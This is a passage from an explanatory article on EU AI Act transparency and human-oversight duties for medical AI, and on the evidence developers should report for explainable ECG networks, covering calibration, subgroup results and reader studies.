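Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Developers must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".

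Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and remain aware of automation bias. The article mentions interpretation tools that they might use.

Neither article requires a heatmap or any other particular form of explanation. A heatmap alone would not satisfy them, since it gives no accuracy figures or limits of use, and a persuasive one could increase the automation bias that Article 14 is meant to control. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage, so it might cover some ECG products, but not medical devices in general.

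These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed their start for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For uses listed in Annex III, the duties start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

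The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed a plan to move devices to a part of the AI Act where they would keep the high-risk label but lose most of the duties that come with it. The July regulation moved only machinery, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025), which is not yet law, would also alter the Act's list of products. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) says the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework.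 The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

### Three layers of evidence

Bhardwaj and colleagues divide the evidence for explainable AI into predictor performance, explanation faithfulness and effect on clinical decisions. They do not provide a full checklist, but the weaknesses of existing ECG studies suggest what developers should report:

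| Layer | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Predictor performance | Accuracy at outside hospitals, sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, reliability of the probabilities, results by patient group and recording device |
| Explanation faithfulness | Attribution method and settings, perturbation results compared with random points and tall waves, maps from untrained and retrained networks |
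| Effect on decisions | Clinicians' accuracy with the prediction alone and with the explanation added, separately for right and wrong predictions; confidence, overruled predictions, and changes in tests or treatment |

A developer who offers no explanation can leave out the second layer of evidence but still needs the other two. Adding a heatmap therefore requires more evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues want reporting standards to distinguish explanations that have passed technical tests from those tested for their effect on decisions. For the latter, they suggest reader studies and comparisons of how clinicians manage patients in routine work with and without attribution maps.

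Success in one layer does not guarantee success in another. Doctors in a hurry may ignore a faithful map. An unfaithful map could improve diagnoses just by making a tired doctor look at the ECG again. A written reminder might do that equally well, without implying anything about the network's reasoning. The evidence a map needs also depends on its intended use. A map that only developers will use to look for shortcuts needs evidence of faithfulness, but not a trial with cardiologists.

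### Other guides to reliance

A doctor could judge how far to rely on a prediction better from a calibrated probability than from a heatmap. When a calibrated network gives patients a 20% probability of having a disease, about 20% of them have it. The doctor can compare the probability directly with the threshold for ordering a scan.

Calibration can fail when a hospital uses the network on patients unlike those it was calibrated on. Suppose developers calibrate a network in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and it is then used in a screening programme where only 1% do. The odds of disease before the test fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11. If the disease looks the same on both groups' ECGs, an output of 50% now corresponds to odds of 1/11, or a probability of about 8%. Each hospital therefore has to check the probabilities on its own patients.

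Doctors who know when a network tends to fail can judge when to distrust even a confident prediction. Jia and colleagues explain that models trained on adults misclassify children's ECGs, because heart rate, conduction and the heart's electrical axis change with age. They also describe Brugada syndrome, an inherited disorder whose typical ECG pattern can disappear for long periods and return during a fever. A network that relies on this pattern will miss the disorder in an ECG recorded while the pattern is absent. A warning that a normal result does not rule out the disease applies to every such patient, whereas a heatmap of a normal-looking ECG would give the doctor no reason for concern. But warnings cover only the failures that someone has already discovered.

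Results for each patient group can reveal problems that don't show in the overall average. Jia and colleagues report that general-purpose language models, including the now outdated GPT-4o, had a specificity of around 30% on children's ECGs, so they wrongly flagged about 70% of healthy children. A positive result hardly changed the odds of disease, however convincing the model's explanation. If 5% of the children tested had a disorder, about 5% of those with a positive result would have it.

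Performance figures from small groups are imprecise. If a network detects 36 of 40 cases in one group, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. If it detects 360 of 400, the sensitivity is the same, but the interval narrows to about 87% to 93%. Developers should report the number of cases in each group as well as the percentage.

Probabilities, warnings and group results also need testing with doctors. In Khanna and colleagues' prescription experiment, showing probabilities did not clearly protect students from wrong advice, and GPT-4o was hardly more accurate when it was more confident. Doctors may ignore a warning that appears too often. A reader study could show doctors a prediction alone, with a heatmap, or with a calibrated probability and relevant warnings, and measure how often they correctly overrule the network in each case.
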